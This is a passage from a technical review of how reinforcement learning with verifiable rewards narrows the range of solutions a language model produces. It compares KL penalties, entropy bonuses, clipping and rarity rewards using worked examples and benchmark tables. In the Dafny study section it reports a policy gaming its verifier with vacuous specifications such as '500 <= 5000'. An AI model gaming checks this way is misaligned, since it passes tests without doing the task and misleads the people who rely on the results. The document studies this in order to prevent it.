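Dymetman tested the argument on a problem small enough to calculate exactly. An output is a sequence of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2, so there are 27 possible sequences. A sequence is valid if its first and last tokens match, which leaves nine. In the main example, the base model produces a valid sequence about 35% of the time.

The trained policy is a bigram model, so its probabilities for each token depend only on the previous token. It must use the same probabilities for the third token after 0, 2 as after 1, 2. It can't represent the filtered model, which spreads its probability over all nine valid sequences. Starting from the base model each time, Dymetman trained a separate policy for each penalty in a range, using exact gradients and no sampling.

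| 1/β | Entropy | Where the probability is |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.52 | 37% on 000, the rest over many sequences |
| 5 | 1.10 | 63% on 000, 20% on 111, 14% on 222 |
| 10 | 0.22 | 97% on 000 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 99.6% on 000 |

At 1/β = 5, the trained policy puts 97% of its probability on three sequences that it can produce by copying the previous token, and at 1/β = 10 it puts 97% on just one. The filtered model gives about 49% of its probability to the six valid sequences that don't repeat a single token, but the trained policies give them almost none.

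As the penalty weakens, the policy first moves closer to the filtered model in total variation distance, because it gives up invalid sequences, and then moves away as it concentrates on too few valid ones. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability and ranges from 0 to 1. It rises to about 0.67, while the best bigram policy that Dymetman found by this measure has a distance of 0.37. The forward KL divergence from the filtered model to the policy is more sensitive to neglected solutions, and it rises throughout. These curves compare finished policies trained with different penalties, so they don't show how one policy changes during training.

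Dymetman also calculated which bigram policy has the smallest forward KL divergence from the filtered model. It covers the nine valid sequences much better, but its validity is only 0.39, barely above the base model's. A bigram policy is too limited to both cover the valid outputs and avoid the invalid ones, so a trainer who needs working programs might reasonably accept the narrower policy.

The bigram limit explains why six of the nine sequences are lost, but not why the remaining three collapse to one. For a bigram policy to be valid every time, each middle token must lead back to a single first token, so the policy can keep at most three sequences. It can keep 000, 111 and 222, which always scores higher than keeping only one of them because it stays closer to the base model. If the base model gave the three sequences equal probability, the advantage would be β·ln 3, or 0.11 at β = 0.1.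 The collapse to one must therefore come from the way training proceeds.

A further experiment supports this. Dymetman replaced the bigram policy with one that could represent the filtered model, but it still collapsed when trained from the base model with a small β. It collapsed much less when training started from a policy already trained with a moderate penalty. As in the softmax model, validity rises so steeply early on that the policy concentrates on a few outputs before the penalty has much effect.

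The general claim is that a small β drives a limited policy towards a few valid outputs. Dymetman calls this a qualitative prediction, not a formal guarantee. The bigram experiment makes the prediction plausible, but it doesn't show how closely a modern language model, which can condition on every earlier token, could approach the filtered model on real programming tasks.

### Is the target itself too narrow?

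GX-Chen and colleagues start from the same expression for the ideal policy but reach a different conclusion. They want every high-reward output to have a high probability. By that standard, a policy that writes a loop 100 times as often as a formula has already collapsed, and a perfect optimiser would produce that policy whenever the base model started with that ratio. They conclude that the policy that maximises the usual objective is often concentrated, so even unlimited computing power would not prevent the collapse.

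This is right about the objective, but for binary rewards it describes a failure to widen the range of solutions, not a narrowing. With graded rewards, the ideal policy can be much narrower than the base model, and then the objective itself causes the narrowing.

Their remedy, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), changes the rewards. In each batch the trainer finds the good output that the base model considers most likely and uses it as an anchor, z. Any good output y then receives the reward

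r(z) + β·ln(a(z)/a(y))

in place of its own. A less likely output earns a bonus just large enough to cancel the base model's preference. Substituting this reward into the formula for the ideal policy gives every good output the same weight, a(z)·exp(r(z)/β). The bonuses are often small. An output 100 times less likely than the anchor gets 0.46 more at β = 0.1, and 0.0046 more at β = 0.001.

GX-Chen and colleagues tested MARA by training Qwen2.5-3B to answer with either 1 or 2 and rewarding both answers equally. Across several seeds and values of β, all but one run under the ordinary objective ended up with a single answer. Under MARA, many runs gave the two answers almost equally often, and the rewards were about as high.

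With equal rewards, the ideal policy keeps the base model's ratio of 1s to 2s, so unless that ratio was already extreme, the ordinary runs narrowed further than the objective required. Most of the collapsed runs settled on 1, which the base model favours. The ideal policy is the same for every seed, so a run that settled on 2 would have missed it entirely. The experiment is good evidence that MARA works on this task, but slow and lopsided training explains the collapse at least as well as the choice of target does.

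MARA equalises probability across individual outputs rather than across algorithms, which is a limitation for code that a choice between two digits can't reveal. If there were 900 valid ways to write a loop and 100 ways to write the formula, the ideal policy under MARA would use a loop 90% of the time. It might spread its probability over many versions of one method that differ only in their variable names.

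Results from chemistry are similar, with MARA finding more distinct molecules but not clearly more kinds of molecule. GX-Chen and colleagues added MARA to REINVENT, a reinforcement-learning method for designing drug molecules, and counted the different molecules that scored above a threshold within a fixed number of evaluations. On one task, the average count over five seeds rose from 6,569 to 6,834. A coarser count, which treats molecules with similar substructures as alike, went from 67 to 59, with standard deviations of 3 and 8. On a second task, the coarser count went from 35 to 36.

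### Is the penalty pointing the wrong way?

KL divergence isn't symmetric, and a third group of researchers blames the direction that is usually used. The usual penalty, reverse KL or KL(π‖a), averages over the policy's outputs. Forward KL, KL(a‖π), averages over the base model's outputs and becomes large when the policy gives almost no probability to something the base model often writes. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that reverse KL speeds up the loss of solutions and that forward KL, or the symmetric Jensen-Shannon divergence, can prevent it.

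Two outputs with equal rewards also keep the base model's ratio in the ideal policy when the penalty is reversed to forward KL. GX-Chen and colleagues show that the optimum is then β·a(y)/(Λ − r(y)), where Λ is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. In their experiment with 1s and 2s, MARA also kept more variety than the ordinary objective when both used forward KL.

The direction of the KL penalty can still make a difference during training. In the softmax model, a forward KL penalty changes an output's logit at the rate β(a_i − p_i). If a mode's probability has fallen from 0.05 in the base model to 0.001, the penalty raises its logit at a rate of 0.049β, and this rate doesn't shrink as the mode becomes rarer. Suppose the common mode's probability has risen from 0.10 to 0.99, and that of failures has fallen from 0.85 to 0.009. A reverse KL penalty then raises the rare mode's logit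 at a rate of only 0.006β, about one-eighth as fast. But forward KL also pushes the policy back towards the base model's failures, raising their logit at a rate of 0.84β in this example.

Li and colleagues avoid much of that problem in their method, DPH-RL, by applying the divergence only to prompts that the base model already solves well:

1. Before training, the base model writes eight answers to each prompt.
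2. Prompts with enough correct answers, at least six of eight for the Llama model, go into a retention set. The rest go into an exploration set.
3. On the exploration set, the policy trains on the verifier's reward with no KL penalty.
4. On the retention set, the policy trains only to stay close to the base model, using stored correct answers.

With forward KL, the last step is ordinary supervised training on samples from a distribution close to the filtered model. Dymetman recommends a similar target because forward KL from the filtered model is a usable training objective, whereas reverse KL to it is infinite for any policy that gives any probability to an invalid output, and language models always do.

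In the main test, Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write SQL queries for a set of database questions called Bird, then tested it on Bird and on another set, Spider. "Greedy" is the score when the model always writes its most probable next token. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Bird, greedy | Bird, pass@16 | Spider, greedy | Spider, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 42.4 | 75.0 | 71.0 | 93.2 |
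| GRPO, no KL penalty | 58.5 | 67.7 | 73.0 | 80.6 |
| Reverse KL | 60.0 | 71.8 | 71.0 | 80.6 |
| DPH-RL, forward KL | 60.4 | 71.6 | 77.4 | 85.7 |
| DPH-RL, Jensen-Shannon | 62.8 | 72.4 | 76.0 | 84.1 |

Forward and reverse KL give practically equal pass@16 on Bird, but forward KL is 5.1 points better on Spider. None of these trained policies matches the base model's pass@16 on either set.

The comparison doesn't isolate the direction of the divergence, since DPH-RL also splits the prompts and trains on stored correct answers. Changing the split can matter just as much. When Li and colleagues lowered the threshold for the retention set from six correct answers to five, pass@16 on Spider under Jensen-Shannon rose from 84.1 to 88.9. The weight on the divergence matters too. The Jensen-Shannon row in the table uses a weight of 0.2, while reverse KL had a weight of 0.01. With a weight of 0.01,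 Jensen-Shannon scored 68.1 on Bird and 80.8 on Spider, no better overall than reverse KL. (Equal weights on different divergences don't necessarily mean equal strength, but the gain clearly isn't automatic.)

Using every prompt for both exploration and retention gave the highest pass@16, at 76.6 on Bird and 90.3 on Spider. The Bird score beat the base model's, but the greedy score on Bird fell to 57.4, lower than plain GRPO's. Training on the base model's correct answers seems to preserve what the policy could already solve but somewhat limit what it learns.

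The policies trained on SQL were also tested on six mathematics benchmarks. The base model averaged 60.4%, compared with 52.4% after GRPO with no KL penalty, 48.5% with reverse KL and 61.0% with forward KL. The reverse KL penalty applied only to outputs for the training prompts, so it gave little direct protection to the model's behaviour on other kinds of prompt. That doesn't explain why reverse KL did worse than no penalty, or why forward KL did better, since DPH-RL also stored answers only to SQL questions.

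None of these scores measures the number of different solutions to the same problem. Li and colleagues report that a policy trained with reverse KL used one style of solution, while one trained with forward KL used several. This fits their argument, but it isn't a count of distinct valid queries.

### What the three accounts share

| Account | Main cause of lost variety | Proposed change |
|---|---|---|
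| GX-Chen and colleagues | The ideal policy is already concentrated | Give less likely good outputs a larger reward |
| Dymetman | The policy can't reach a sound target | Measure forward divergence from the filtered model |
| Li and colleagues | Reverse KL discourages coverage | Use forward KL or Jensen-Shannon on correct base-model answers |

None of the three expects a small reverse KL penalty to keep a policy varied in practice. GX-Chen et al. and Dymetman also agree on the mathematics of the ideal policy. They disagree mostly about what variety the policy should have. The filtered model is an acceptable target for a trainer who wants to keep the base model's range of solutions, but not for one who wants rare algorithms to appear as often as common ones.

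The sharpest disagreement is over whether the direction of the KL penalty matters. GX-Chen and colleagues say that coverage depends mainly on the rewards, the base model and β, while Li and colleagues say that the direction is a primary cause of collapse. The formulas support GX-Chen and colleagues once a policy has converged, but the softmax calculation gives Li and colleagues some support before then. Real runs stop long before convergence, so the direction could matter. A fair test would compare the two directions on the same prompts and stored answers, with the KL weight tuned separately for each.

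### Stronger penalties in practice

If reverse KL training reached its ideal policy, changing β would change validity but not the variety among valid outputs. When d'Aliberti and colleagues varied β on ModeBench with their smallest model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a stronger penalty kept PCMD higher but lowered pass@8. These results are averages over the three kinds of task on which the untrained model had enough correct answers to measure PCMD. The change in PCMD suggests that policies trained under the weaker penalties had moved well away from the base model's proportions.

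They also compared the penalty with replay, in which the trainer stores one example of each valid mode that turns up during training and keeps training on all of them equally. At the same level of diversity, replay had the higher pass@8 on average. But the KL penalty did better on the Python and PantryPlan tasks, where the base model's answers were already very varied, so staying close to it preserved a wide range of solutions. A KL penalty can keep only the variety that the base model has.

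These results come from a very small model writing very short answers, but they suggest sampling the base model before choosing a penalty. If its valid programs already use several algorithms, a stronger penalty may be worth some loss of validity. If nearly all of them use the same algorithm, even a perfectly effective penalty would preserve that imbalance.

Two runs with the same KL coefficient β can also end with very different amounts of variety. *ReCo* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) compares models trained on mathematics problems with GRPO and with a modified version of it. The modified version gives less weight to answers the policy is likely to repeat and makes smaller updates to tokens whose probability is approaching 1. Both methods used a β of 0.001 and otherwise the same settings.

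During training, Park and colleagues drew 16 answers per problem from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and compared the first 300 characters of each. At the start, nearly every opening was different under both GRPO and ReCo. By step 580, the share of unique openings had dropped to 0.66 under GRPO but only to 0.95 under ReCo. These shares include wrong answers, and two different openings may lead to the same solution method.

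A separate comparison, with the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, included only correct answers, so failed answers can't explain the differences in wording. Word-level diversity was higher under ReCo on all three competition sets (0.269 vs. 0.259, 0.418 vs. 0.351, and 0.260 vs. 0.215).

The two methods used the same penalty coefficient but may have ended at different distances from the base model. Their results show that how much variety survives depends not only on β but also on how the trainer weights successful answers. ReCo also had a higher average pass@64 for the 7-billion-parameter model, at 72.6% compared with 69.0% under GRPO. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, GRPO reduced average pass@64 from 59.7% to 46.2% despite the penalty, while ReCo reduced it only to 57.5%.

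## Do entropy bonuses and looser clipping keep valid outputs diverse?

Entropy bonuses and looser clipping can keep a policy's token choices varied, but they don't reliably keep its valid programs varied. Both methods act on individual tokens, and many tokens in a program can change without changing how it works. An entropy bonus also makes both unlikely solutions and unlikely failures more probable.

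### The entropy bonus

At each step, the policy π has the prompt and the text written so far, s_t, and gives every possible next token v a probability. The entropy of that choice is

H_t = −Σ_v π(v | s_t) · ln π(v | s_t)

It is zero when one token is certain and 0.69 when two tokens are equally likely. The entropy curve that trainers log is the average of H_t over the tokens the policy writes. An entropy bonus adds that average to the objective:

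J = expected reward + α · (average H_t)

where α sets the strength of the bonus.

In the softmax model, the entropy bonus changes an output's effective reward to r_i − α·ln p_i. Unlike the KL penalty, the bonus doesn't depend on the base model's probabilities, so the optimal policy gives all valid outputs equal probability, even if the base model strongly preferred one. That policy is a more diverse target than the filtered model.

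However, a weak bonus may not get the policy there. For the earlier policy, with probabilities of 0.94 and 0.05 for its two valid modes and 0.01 for failures, the verifier's reward widens the log-ratio between the modes at a rate of 0.0089, and the bonus narrows it at a rate of 0.32α. The two effects balance at an α of about 0.028. At an α of 0.01, the reward's effect is nearly three times as strong as the bonus's.

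### How clipping limits unlikely tokens

GRPO often makes several updates from one batch of samples. Let ρ be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy sampled it. With advantage A, the token contributes

min(ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A)

to the objective, where the clip function holds ρ between the two bounds. If A is positive, the contribution stops growing once ρ reaches 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token that started at 0.01 therefore has nothing to gain beyond 0.012 in that batch. A token that started at 0.90 would reach the bound only at 1.08, which is impossible for a probability, so clipping never limits its growth.

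Clip-higher, introduced with DAPO, raises only the upper bound. With the usual upper setting of 0.28, the token that started at 0.01 can reach 0.0128. This small difference compounds over batches. If each batch raised the token's probability exactly to the bound, reaching 0.5 would take 22 batches under the ordinary setting and 16 under clip-higher.

Unlike an entropy bonus, raising the upper clipping bound (clip-higher) doesn't directly make failed programs more likely, because the bound affects only tokens with a positive advantage. But clip-higher can't help a program that the policy doesn't sample.

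*Understanding and Preventing Entropy Collapse in RLVR with On-Policy Entropy Flow Optimization* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) estimates how each token's update changes the entropy, H_t. To a first approximation, rewarding a token lowers H_t if the token's probability is above exp(−H_t) and raises it otherwise. Penalising a token has the opposite effect. For tokens with probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the threshold is 0.45, so rewarding the first lowers the entropy and rewarding either of the others raises it.

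They applied this estimate to Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which they trained with GRPO on mathematics problems. Over the first 50 steps, updates that lowered entropy greatly outweighed those that raised it. Average token entropy fell from about 0.25 to nearly zero. In a run with clip-higher, the tokens that still hit the upper bound tended to be ones whose updates would have raised entropy. This helps explain why loosening that bound slows the decline in entropy.

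But clipping isn't the main cause of the decline. Xu and colleagues also trained a version of GRPO that makes only one update per batch. This makes ρ equal to 1 at every update, so clipping has no effect. Entropy still collapsed in much the same way.

### Does a higher reward have to cost entropy?

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave an influential early account of the decline in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*. In runs without any measure to control entropy, they found that performance R and policy entropy H closely followed

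R = −a·exp(H) + b

where a and b are constants fitted to the runs. On this account, the policy pays for reward with entropy, and performance can't rise above b − a, its value when entropy reaches zero. Cui and colleagues traced the loss of entropy to updates that make already likely, high-advantage tokens even more likely.

Later results suggest that this relationship describes a common way of training rather than a general limit. The two GRPO versions that Xu and colleagues compared had very similar entropy curves, but the standard version averaged 45.5% accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and the version with a single update per batch averaged 50.1%, though their learning rates also differed. *The Invisible Leash?* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) reports that two other models, ProRL-1.5B and DAPO-32B, gained accuracy while their token entropy rose. Both were trained with looser upper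 clipping.

### A program can vary without its algorithm changing

A rise in token entropy could mean that a policy is trying more algorithms, or only that it is using more names for the same variables. If every valid program belongs to one mode, the entropy of the valid texts splits into two parts:

entropy of the texts = entropy of the modes + average entropy of the texts within each mode

An entropy bonus can increase the second part while the first falls. In the summing task, suppose one policy writes program A, the loop, half the time and program C, the formula, the other half, always with the same variable names. Its text entropy is 0.69, and its PCMD is 0.5 if the rule groups programs by algorithm. A second policy always writes the loop but chooses between two names for the running total and, independently, between two names for the counter. Its text entropy is 1.39, twice as high,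 but its PCMD is zero. Comments allow even more variation, because they can contain dozens of tokens that don't affect the program.

Wu and colleagues found a similar mismatch in mathematics when they compared token entropy with the entropy of the final answers. They drew 32 responses per problem from five models trained with RLVR and from their starting models. The figures below are averages over five benchmarks.

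| Trained model | Accuracy | Token entropy | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL-1.5B | 54.5% to 65.4% | 0.44 to 0.52 | 1.30 to 0.66 |
| DAPO-32B | 43.0% to 61.3% | 0.18 to 0.29 | 1.61 to 0.61 |
| AceReason-7B | 69.2% to 75.2% | 0.37 to 0.23 | 0.75 to 0.50 |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | 69.2% to 74.7% | 0.37 to 0.16 | 0.75 to 0.54 |
| AceReason-14B | 75.4% to 79.6% | 0.33 to 0.14 | 0.54 to 0.38 |

Answer entropy fell in all five models, although token entropy rose in two of them. AceReason-7B and Skywork-OR1-7B started from the same model and reached almost the same accuracy, but Skywork had lower token entropy and higher answer entropy. Wu and colleagues suggest that token entropy may rise because longer or more elaborate reasoning adds points where the model has to choose. Length alone can't explain both rises, since DAPO's responses became much longer but ProRL's became shorter.

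Answer entropy can fall just because a model makes fewer mistakes, so the falls don't show that the models lost valid solutions. These problems normally have one right answer, so a perfect model would have an answer entropy of zero. If a model gets 16 of 32 answers right and gives 16 different wrong ones, its answer entropy is 2.08. If it improves to 29 right and 3 different wrong ones, its entropy drops to 0.41. Answer entropy also can't distinguish between correct answers reached by different methods.

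A test by Wu and colleagues comes closer to measuring lost solutions. They sampled up to thousands of responses per problem, on mathematics and other tasks, and checked which correct solutions each model could find. ProRL's training combined looser clipping, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model to prevent entropy collapse. Its first version found 36 correct solutions that its base model had missed but lost 163 that the base model had found, so keeping token entropy high was not enough to preserve every solution.

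Yu and colleagues propose measuring entropy separately for outputs that pass and outputs that fail, which removes part of the ambiguity. But entropy measured on program text still includes differences in names and comments among valid programs. Detecting a loss of algorithms also requires a rule for grouping valid programs by algorithm.

### What happened when trainers tried them

Xu and colleagues compared an entropy bonus with α = 0.01, clip-higher with an upper setting of 0.28, and their own method, OPEFO. OPEFO estimates how much each token's update will raise or lower entropy. It then applies a factor of 1 + λ to the updates that raise entropy and 1 − λ to those that lower it, choosing λ for each batch so that the total estimated increase equals the total estimated decrease. For example, if the increases add up to 1 and the decreases to 3, λ is 0.5 and both totals become 1.5.

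All the runs below used Qwen2.5-Math-7B with eight responses per problem. Average accuracy covers six mathematics benchmarks, and the other columns give pass@32 on three of them. All figures are percentages.

| Training | Average accuracy | AIME25 | AMC23 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 45.5 | 38.4 | 93.7 | 92.5 |
| GRPO with entropy bonus | 47.8 | 33.6 | 90.8 | 92.0 |
| GRPO with clip-higher | 49.8 | 37.6 | 94.6 | 92.7 |
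| GRPO, one update per batch | 50.1 | 41.2 | 94.8 | 93.3 |
| OPEFO | 52.4 | 43.3 | 95.6 | 94.1 |

The entropy bonus raised average accuracy but lowered pass@32 on all three sets, although better exploration would be expected to raise it. After about 400 steps, entropy grew out of control and the responses became much longer. Clip-higher slowed the entropy collapse, but entropy oscillated and pass@32 hardly changed. OPEFO kept entropy steadier and had the highest scores, but it also makes only one update per batch, so the fair comparison is with the fourth row. Some of the gaps are small, and one problem on AIME25 is worth 3.3 points.

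One likely reason for the runaway entropy is that the bonus doesn't fade as the policy improves. In a unanimous group, the entropy bonus still affects the update, but the verifier's reward doesn't. As more groups become unanimous, a constant α can therefore influence training more. Xu and colleagues warn that the bonus can dominate the advantage signal, but they didn't test whether unanimous groups caused the runaway.

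On ordinary programming tasks, Le Bronnec and colleagues found that an entropy bonus didn't help. In a short comparison, they trained Qwen3-4B on MBPP with and without one:

| Training | pass@1 | pass@10 | pass@100 | JPlag diversity | Vendi score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness reward | 75.1% | 85.3% | 90.5% | 0.301 | 1.21 |
| With entropy bonus | 74.3% | 82.8% | 87.6% | 0.302 | 1.20 |

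The entropy bonus left structural variety almost unchanged and lowered pass@10 and pass@100 by about three points each. In the same comparison, a direct reward for structural difference raised JPlag diversity to 0.822, so the policy could write more varied programs when rewarded for them. The comparison covers one model on one set of short tasks and wasn't part of the study's five-seed test. A different α might have worked better.

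### The Dafny study

The most favourable result from program verification is in *Re:Form* (2025), where Yan, Che and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models to add formal specifications to Dafny programs. A specification states what a program requires of its inputs and guarantees about its output, and the Dafny verifier tries to prove that the code meets it. They combined an entropy bonus (coefficient 0.02) with a KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) and used four samples per program.

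A specification can pass the verifier and still be useless. When Yan and colleagues rewarded only correct syntax and successful verification, the policy learned to write guarantees such as "500 <= 5000". They therefore added a "subset reward" for specifications that accept every input a reference specification accepts and guarantee at least as much about the output.

To measure diversity, they turned each guarantee into a vector with an embedding model and calculated the variance of the vectors across up to 128 samples. The effect of the KL penalty and entropy bonus depended on whether the policy also earned a reward for passing the verifier:

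- Without the verification reward, the policy with both terms became more diverse than the supervised model it started from, and more diverse than every other model in the comparison from two samples onwards. Policies without the two terms fell below the supervised model.
- With the verification reward, the policy with both terms stayed close to the supervised model, at 5,760 compared with 5,700. The policy with the subset reward but neither term scored 5,493.

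The verification reward may have reduced diversity because weak specifications are easier to prove, so the policy can earn the reward more reliably by writing them. This would be another case of training favouring reliable outputs over ambitious ones.

The diversity result doesn't separate the effects of the entropy bonus and the KL penalty, but a second comparison, of success over many samples, does. All the settings had similar single-sample scores until training became unstable. Over 128 samples, the policy trained with the entropy bonus was more likely than the supervised model to find at least one specification as strong as the reference. With the KL penalty alone, or neither term, the policy couldn't beat the supervised model's result with 16 samples. Adding the KL penalty to the entropy bonus improved the result slightly further.

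Despite these gains, training with the entropy bonus was unstable and collapsed after about 100 steps. For all five model sizes, adding both terms also lowered the share of single samples that passed the verifier. That share fell from 75.0% to 73.4% for the 3-billion-parameter model and from 72.4% to 59.0% for the 1.5-billion-parameter model.

The bonus also encouraged useless text. About 80% of outputs continued after a complete Dafny program, compared with about 1% from the supervised model. This makes sense because stopping is also a token choice, and the bonus makes every alternative to stopping more likely. The extra text rarely broke the program, so the reward did little to discourage it. At least 94% of outputs from the models with both terms still had valid syntax.

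Embedding variance is also a poor substitute for a count of distinct valid specifications. It includes specifications that fail, as well as differences between the guarantees within a single program. A policy that wrote the same program 128 times would score the same as one that wrote it once, and that score could be well above zero. The study therefore shows that the two terms kept the generated guarantees more spread out, but not how many different valid specifications the policy could write.

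### Raising entropy only on correct outputs

An entropy bonus applied to every output is more likely to help when a task has many valid answers. Gai and colleagues studied four tasks, none of which involved writing code. They used 200 problems from each task to estimate the average number of unique correct solutions, and measured how adding the bonus changed pass@8.

| Task | Correct solutions per problem | Change in pass@8 |
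|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 1.5 | −9.0% |
| Mathematics | 3.7 | −6.0% |
| Countdown-3 | 6.5 | +1.0% |
| Countdown | 15.7 | +3.4% |

An entropy penalty, which rewards the policy for being less random, had the opposite effect, improving performance on mathematics and reducing it on Countdown. Four tasks are too few to establish a rule, especially since they differ in more than the number of solutions, but the pattern has a simple explanation.

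When the entropy bonus moves probability away from a policy's most likely output, some of it goes to other valid outputs and some to invalid ones. Suppose a problem has 1,000 possible outputs, and α = 0.2 in the softmax model. The ideal policy then makes each valid output 148 times as likely as each invalid one, so it passes 23% of the time if 2 outputs are valid and 71% of the time if 16 are. The same bonus therefore lowers the pass rate much more when few outputs are valid.

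This suggests that an entropy bonus should work well for code, since even a simple function can be written as a huge number of correct programs. The result on MBPP doesn't support that prediction. Most of those programs may be rewordings of a few algorithms, and the number of possible incorrect programs is also huge.

Gai and colleagues respond to the trade-off with differential smoothing, which treats correct and incorrect outputs differently. Their method, DS-GRPO, changes the advantage A of output y as follows:

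- correct output: A − γ_p · ln π(y)
- incorrect output: A + γ_n · ln π(y)

Here π(y) is the probability of the whole output, and γ_p and γ_n are small positive numbers. Since the logarithm of a probability is negative, unlikely correct outputs gain the most and unlikely incorrect outputs lose the most. This raises entropy among correct outputs and lowers it among incorrect ones.

In the first section's example, two of eight programs passed and each received an advantage of +1.73. Suppose the passing programs have log-probabilities of −10 and −20. With the Countdown settings of γ_p = 0.03 and γ_n = 0.01, their advantages become 2.03 and 2.33, so training now reinforces the rarer one more strongly. The advantage of a failed program with a log-probability of −15 falls from −0.58 to −0.73. The extra term remains when every program in a group passes, so training still favours rarer solutions on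 prompts the policy has already solved.

On Countdown, DS-GRPO improved pass@k by about 4% over GRPO at every sample size tested. On five mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 percentage points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7. Changing the advantage for both correct and incorrect outputs worked better than changing it for only one of the two groups.

A comparison with the base model shows what happens over very large numbers of samples:

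| Samples | GRPO minus base model | DS-GRPO minus base model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.49 | +12.73 |
| 128 | +10.25 | +9.81 |
| 2,048 | +0.71 | +3.98 |
| 8,192 | −3.80 | +1.60 |

With 8,192 samples, ordinary GRPO did worse than the base model, while DS-GRPO still did slightly better. This is consistent with DS-GRPO preserving rare solutions that GRPO had made too unlikely to find, but pass@k doesn't measure how many different solutions either policy produced.

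Gai and colleagues also claim to prove that differential smoothing can match or beat an ordinary entropy bonus on both correctness and diversity, without moving further from the base model. Their diversity measure equals −PCMD when every text counts as its own mode, so a lower value means more variety. But the theorem as printed gives differential smoothing a value at least as high as the ordinary bonus's, which would mean equal or less variety and so doesn't support the claim. Judging by the surrounding argument, the inequality is probably a misprint.

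Even if the theorem holds as intended, the method compares texts instead of algorithms. A program's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so longer programs and those with unusual variable names tend to score lower. A loop with strange names could therefore receive a larger bonus than a conventionally written formula.

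## Can rewards for difference, or replay of rare successes, hold the range open?

Both methods can keep the policy generating more kinds of valid program than the ordinary verifier reward does. Rewards for difference give a copy less credit than an alternative in the same group. Replay stores valid programs and keeps training on them even after the policy has stopped sampling them. Neither method can preserve a solution that the policy has never written, and both need a way to tell programs apart.

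### Giving less credit to copies

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding the Rare*, change one part of GRPO. They divide each output's advantage by a power of the number of outputs in the group that take the same approach:

advantage = z / f^α

Here z is the ordinary GRPO advantage, f is the number of attempts that share the approach, and α is a setting between 0 and 1. A larger language model groups all the attempts by approach, ignoring differences in wording.

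Suppose a group of eight programs for the summing task contains six valid loops, one valid formula, and one failed attempt at a third approach. The mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so z is +0.38 for each valid program and −2.65 for the failed one.

| α | Each loop | Six loops together | The formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary GRPO) | 0.378 | 2.27 | 0.378 |
| 0.5 | 0.154 | 0.93 | 0.378 |
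| 1 | 0.063 | 0.378 | 0.378 |

At α = 1 the two approaches receive the same total credit, however many copies of the loop the group contains.

However, the formula still has to appear in the group. If the policy generates a loop 90% of the time and the formula 1% of the time, nearly every group of eight contains a loop, but only 7.7% contain the formula. The loop then gets about 13 times as much credit as the formula on average, compared with roughly 90 times under ordinary GRPO.

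The count f also includes failures, so a failed program is penalized less when its approach is common. If the failed program had been a seventh loop, its penalty would have shrunk from −2.65 to −0.38. An unusual approach that fails receives the full penalty, so the method could discourage the approaches that are hardest to get right.

Hu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, physics and medicine, but not on code. They summarised each pass@k curve by the area under it, on a scale from 0 to 1. For Qwen2.5-7B with up to 64 samples, the area on AIME competition problems was 0.116 after ordinary GRPO training and 0.160 with the new advantage. On medical cases the two areas were nearly equal, at 0.560 and 0.564.

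Another test measured how many of the known human methods for 20 AIME problems appeared among 32 samples. The trained model covered more methods than the untrained model on four problems and the same number on the other 16. On one geometry problem it found all five known methods, while the untrained model found two. But the comparison didn't include a model trained with ordinary GRPO, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from rewarding rarity.

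### Aiming for an even split

Lochab and colleagues start from a target distribution, the uniform-correct policy, which gives every valid output the same probability and every invalid output none. One argument for this target is robustness. If a policy spreads its probability evenly over ten valid solutions and one of them stops working, perhaps because a library has changed, the policy still succeeds 90% of the time. The late-stage policy in the earlier ten-mode example would succeed less than 5% of the time if its most probable solution stopped working.

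An entropy bonus of any strength leaves some probability on failures, so the optimal policy only approaches the uniform-correct policy as the bonus shrinks to zero. A second argument, that the uniform-correct policy is the exact optimum under any sufficiently weak bonus, is therefore not quite true.

The objective that Lochab and colleagues train on, uniform-correct policy optimization (UCPO), doesn't have this problem:

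L = ln P − τ·KL(u‖q)

Here q is the policy's distribution over valid outputs, u is the uniform distribution over them, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. Neither term can exceed zero, and both are zero only when every output is valid and all valid outputs are equally likely.

UCPO keeps the total advantage of the valid outputs in a group fixed and moves some of it from likely outputs to unlikely ones. If the formula program in the group of eight is one-tenth as probable as each loop program, and τ = 0.2, its advantage rises from 0.38 to 0.63 and each loop program's falls from 0.38 to 0.34. Like differential smoothing, UCPO uses the probability of each program's text, so strange variable names can also increase a program's advantage.

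The main results cover only mathematics. Lochab and colleagues trained three models on competition-style problems and averaged their scores over five benchmarks. All figures are percentages.

| Model | pass@1, GRPO | pass@1, UCPO | pass@64, GRPO | pass@64, UCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
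| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

The largest gain on any single benchmark, 13.3 percentage points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME24, amounts to four problems out of 30. Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of equations in a correct solution that appear in no other correct solution to the same problem. The average share rose from 0.182 under GRPO to 0.215 under UCPO. This measure probably overstates the variety of methods, because two solutions can use the same method with different intermediate steps.

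### Counting what has already appeared

A trainer can also keep a running count of outcomes for each prompt and give a bonus to the uncommon ones. Song and colleagues proposed such bonuses for final answers in mathematics. D'Aliberti and colleagues used ModeBench to test a version that counts the modes of all past successes. It slightly raises the advantage of a surprising valid output and slightly lowers that of an expected one.

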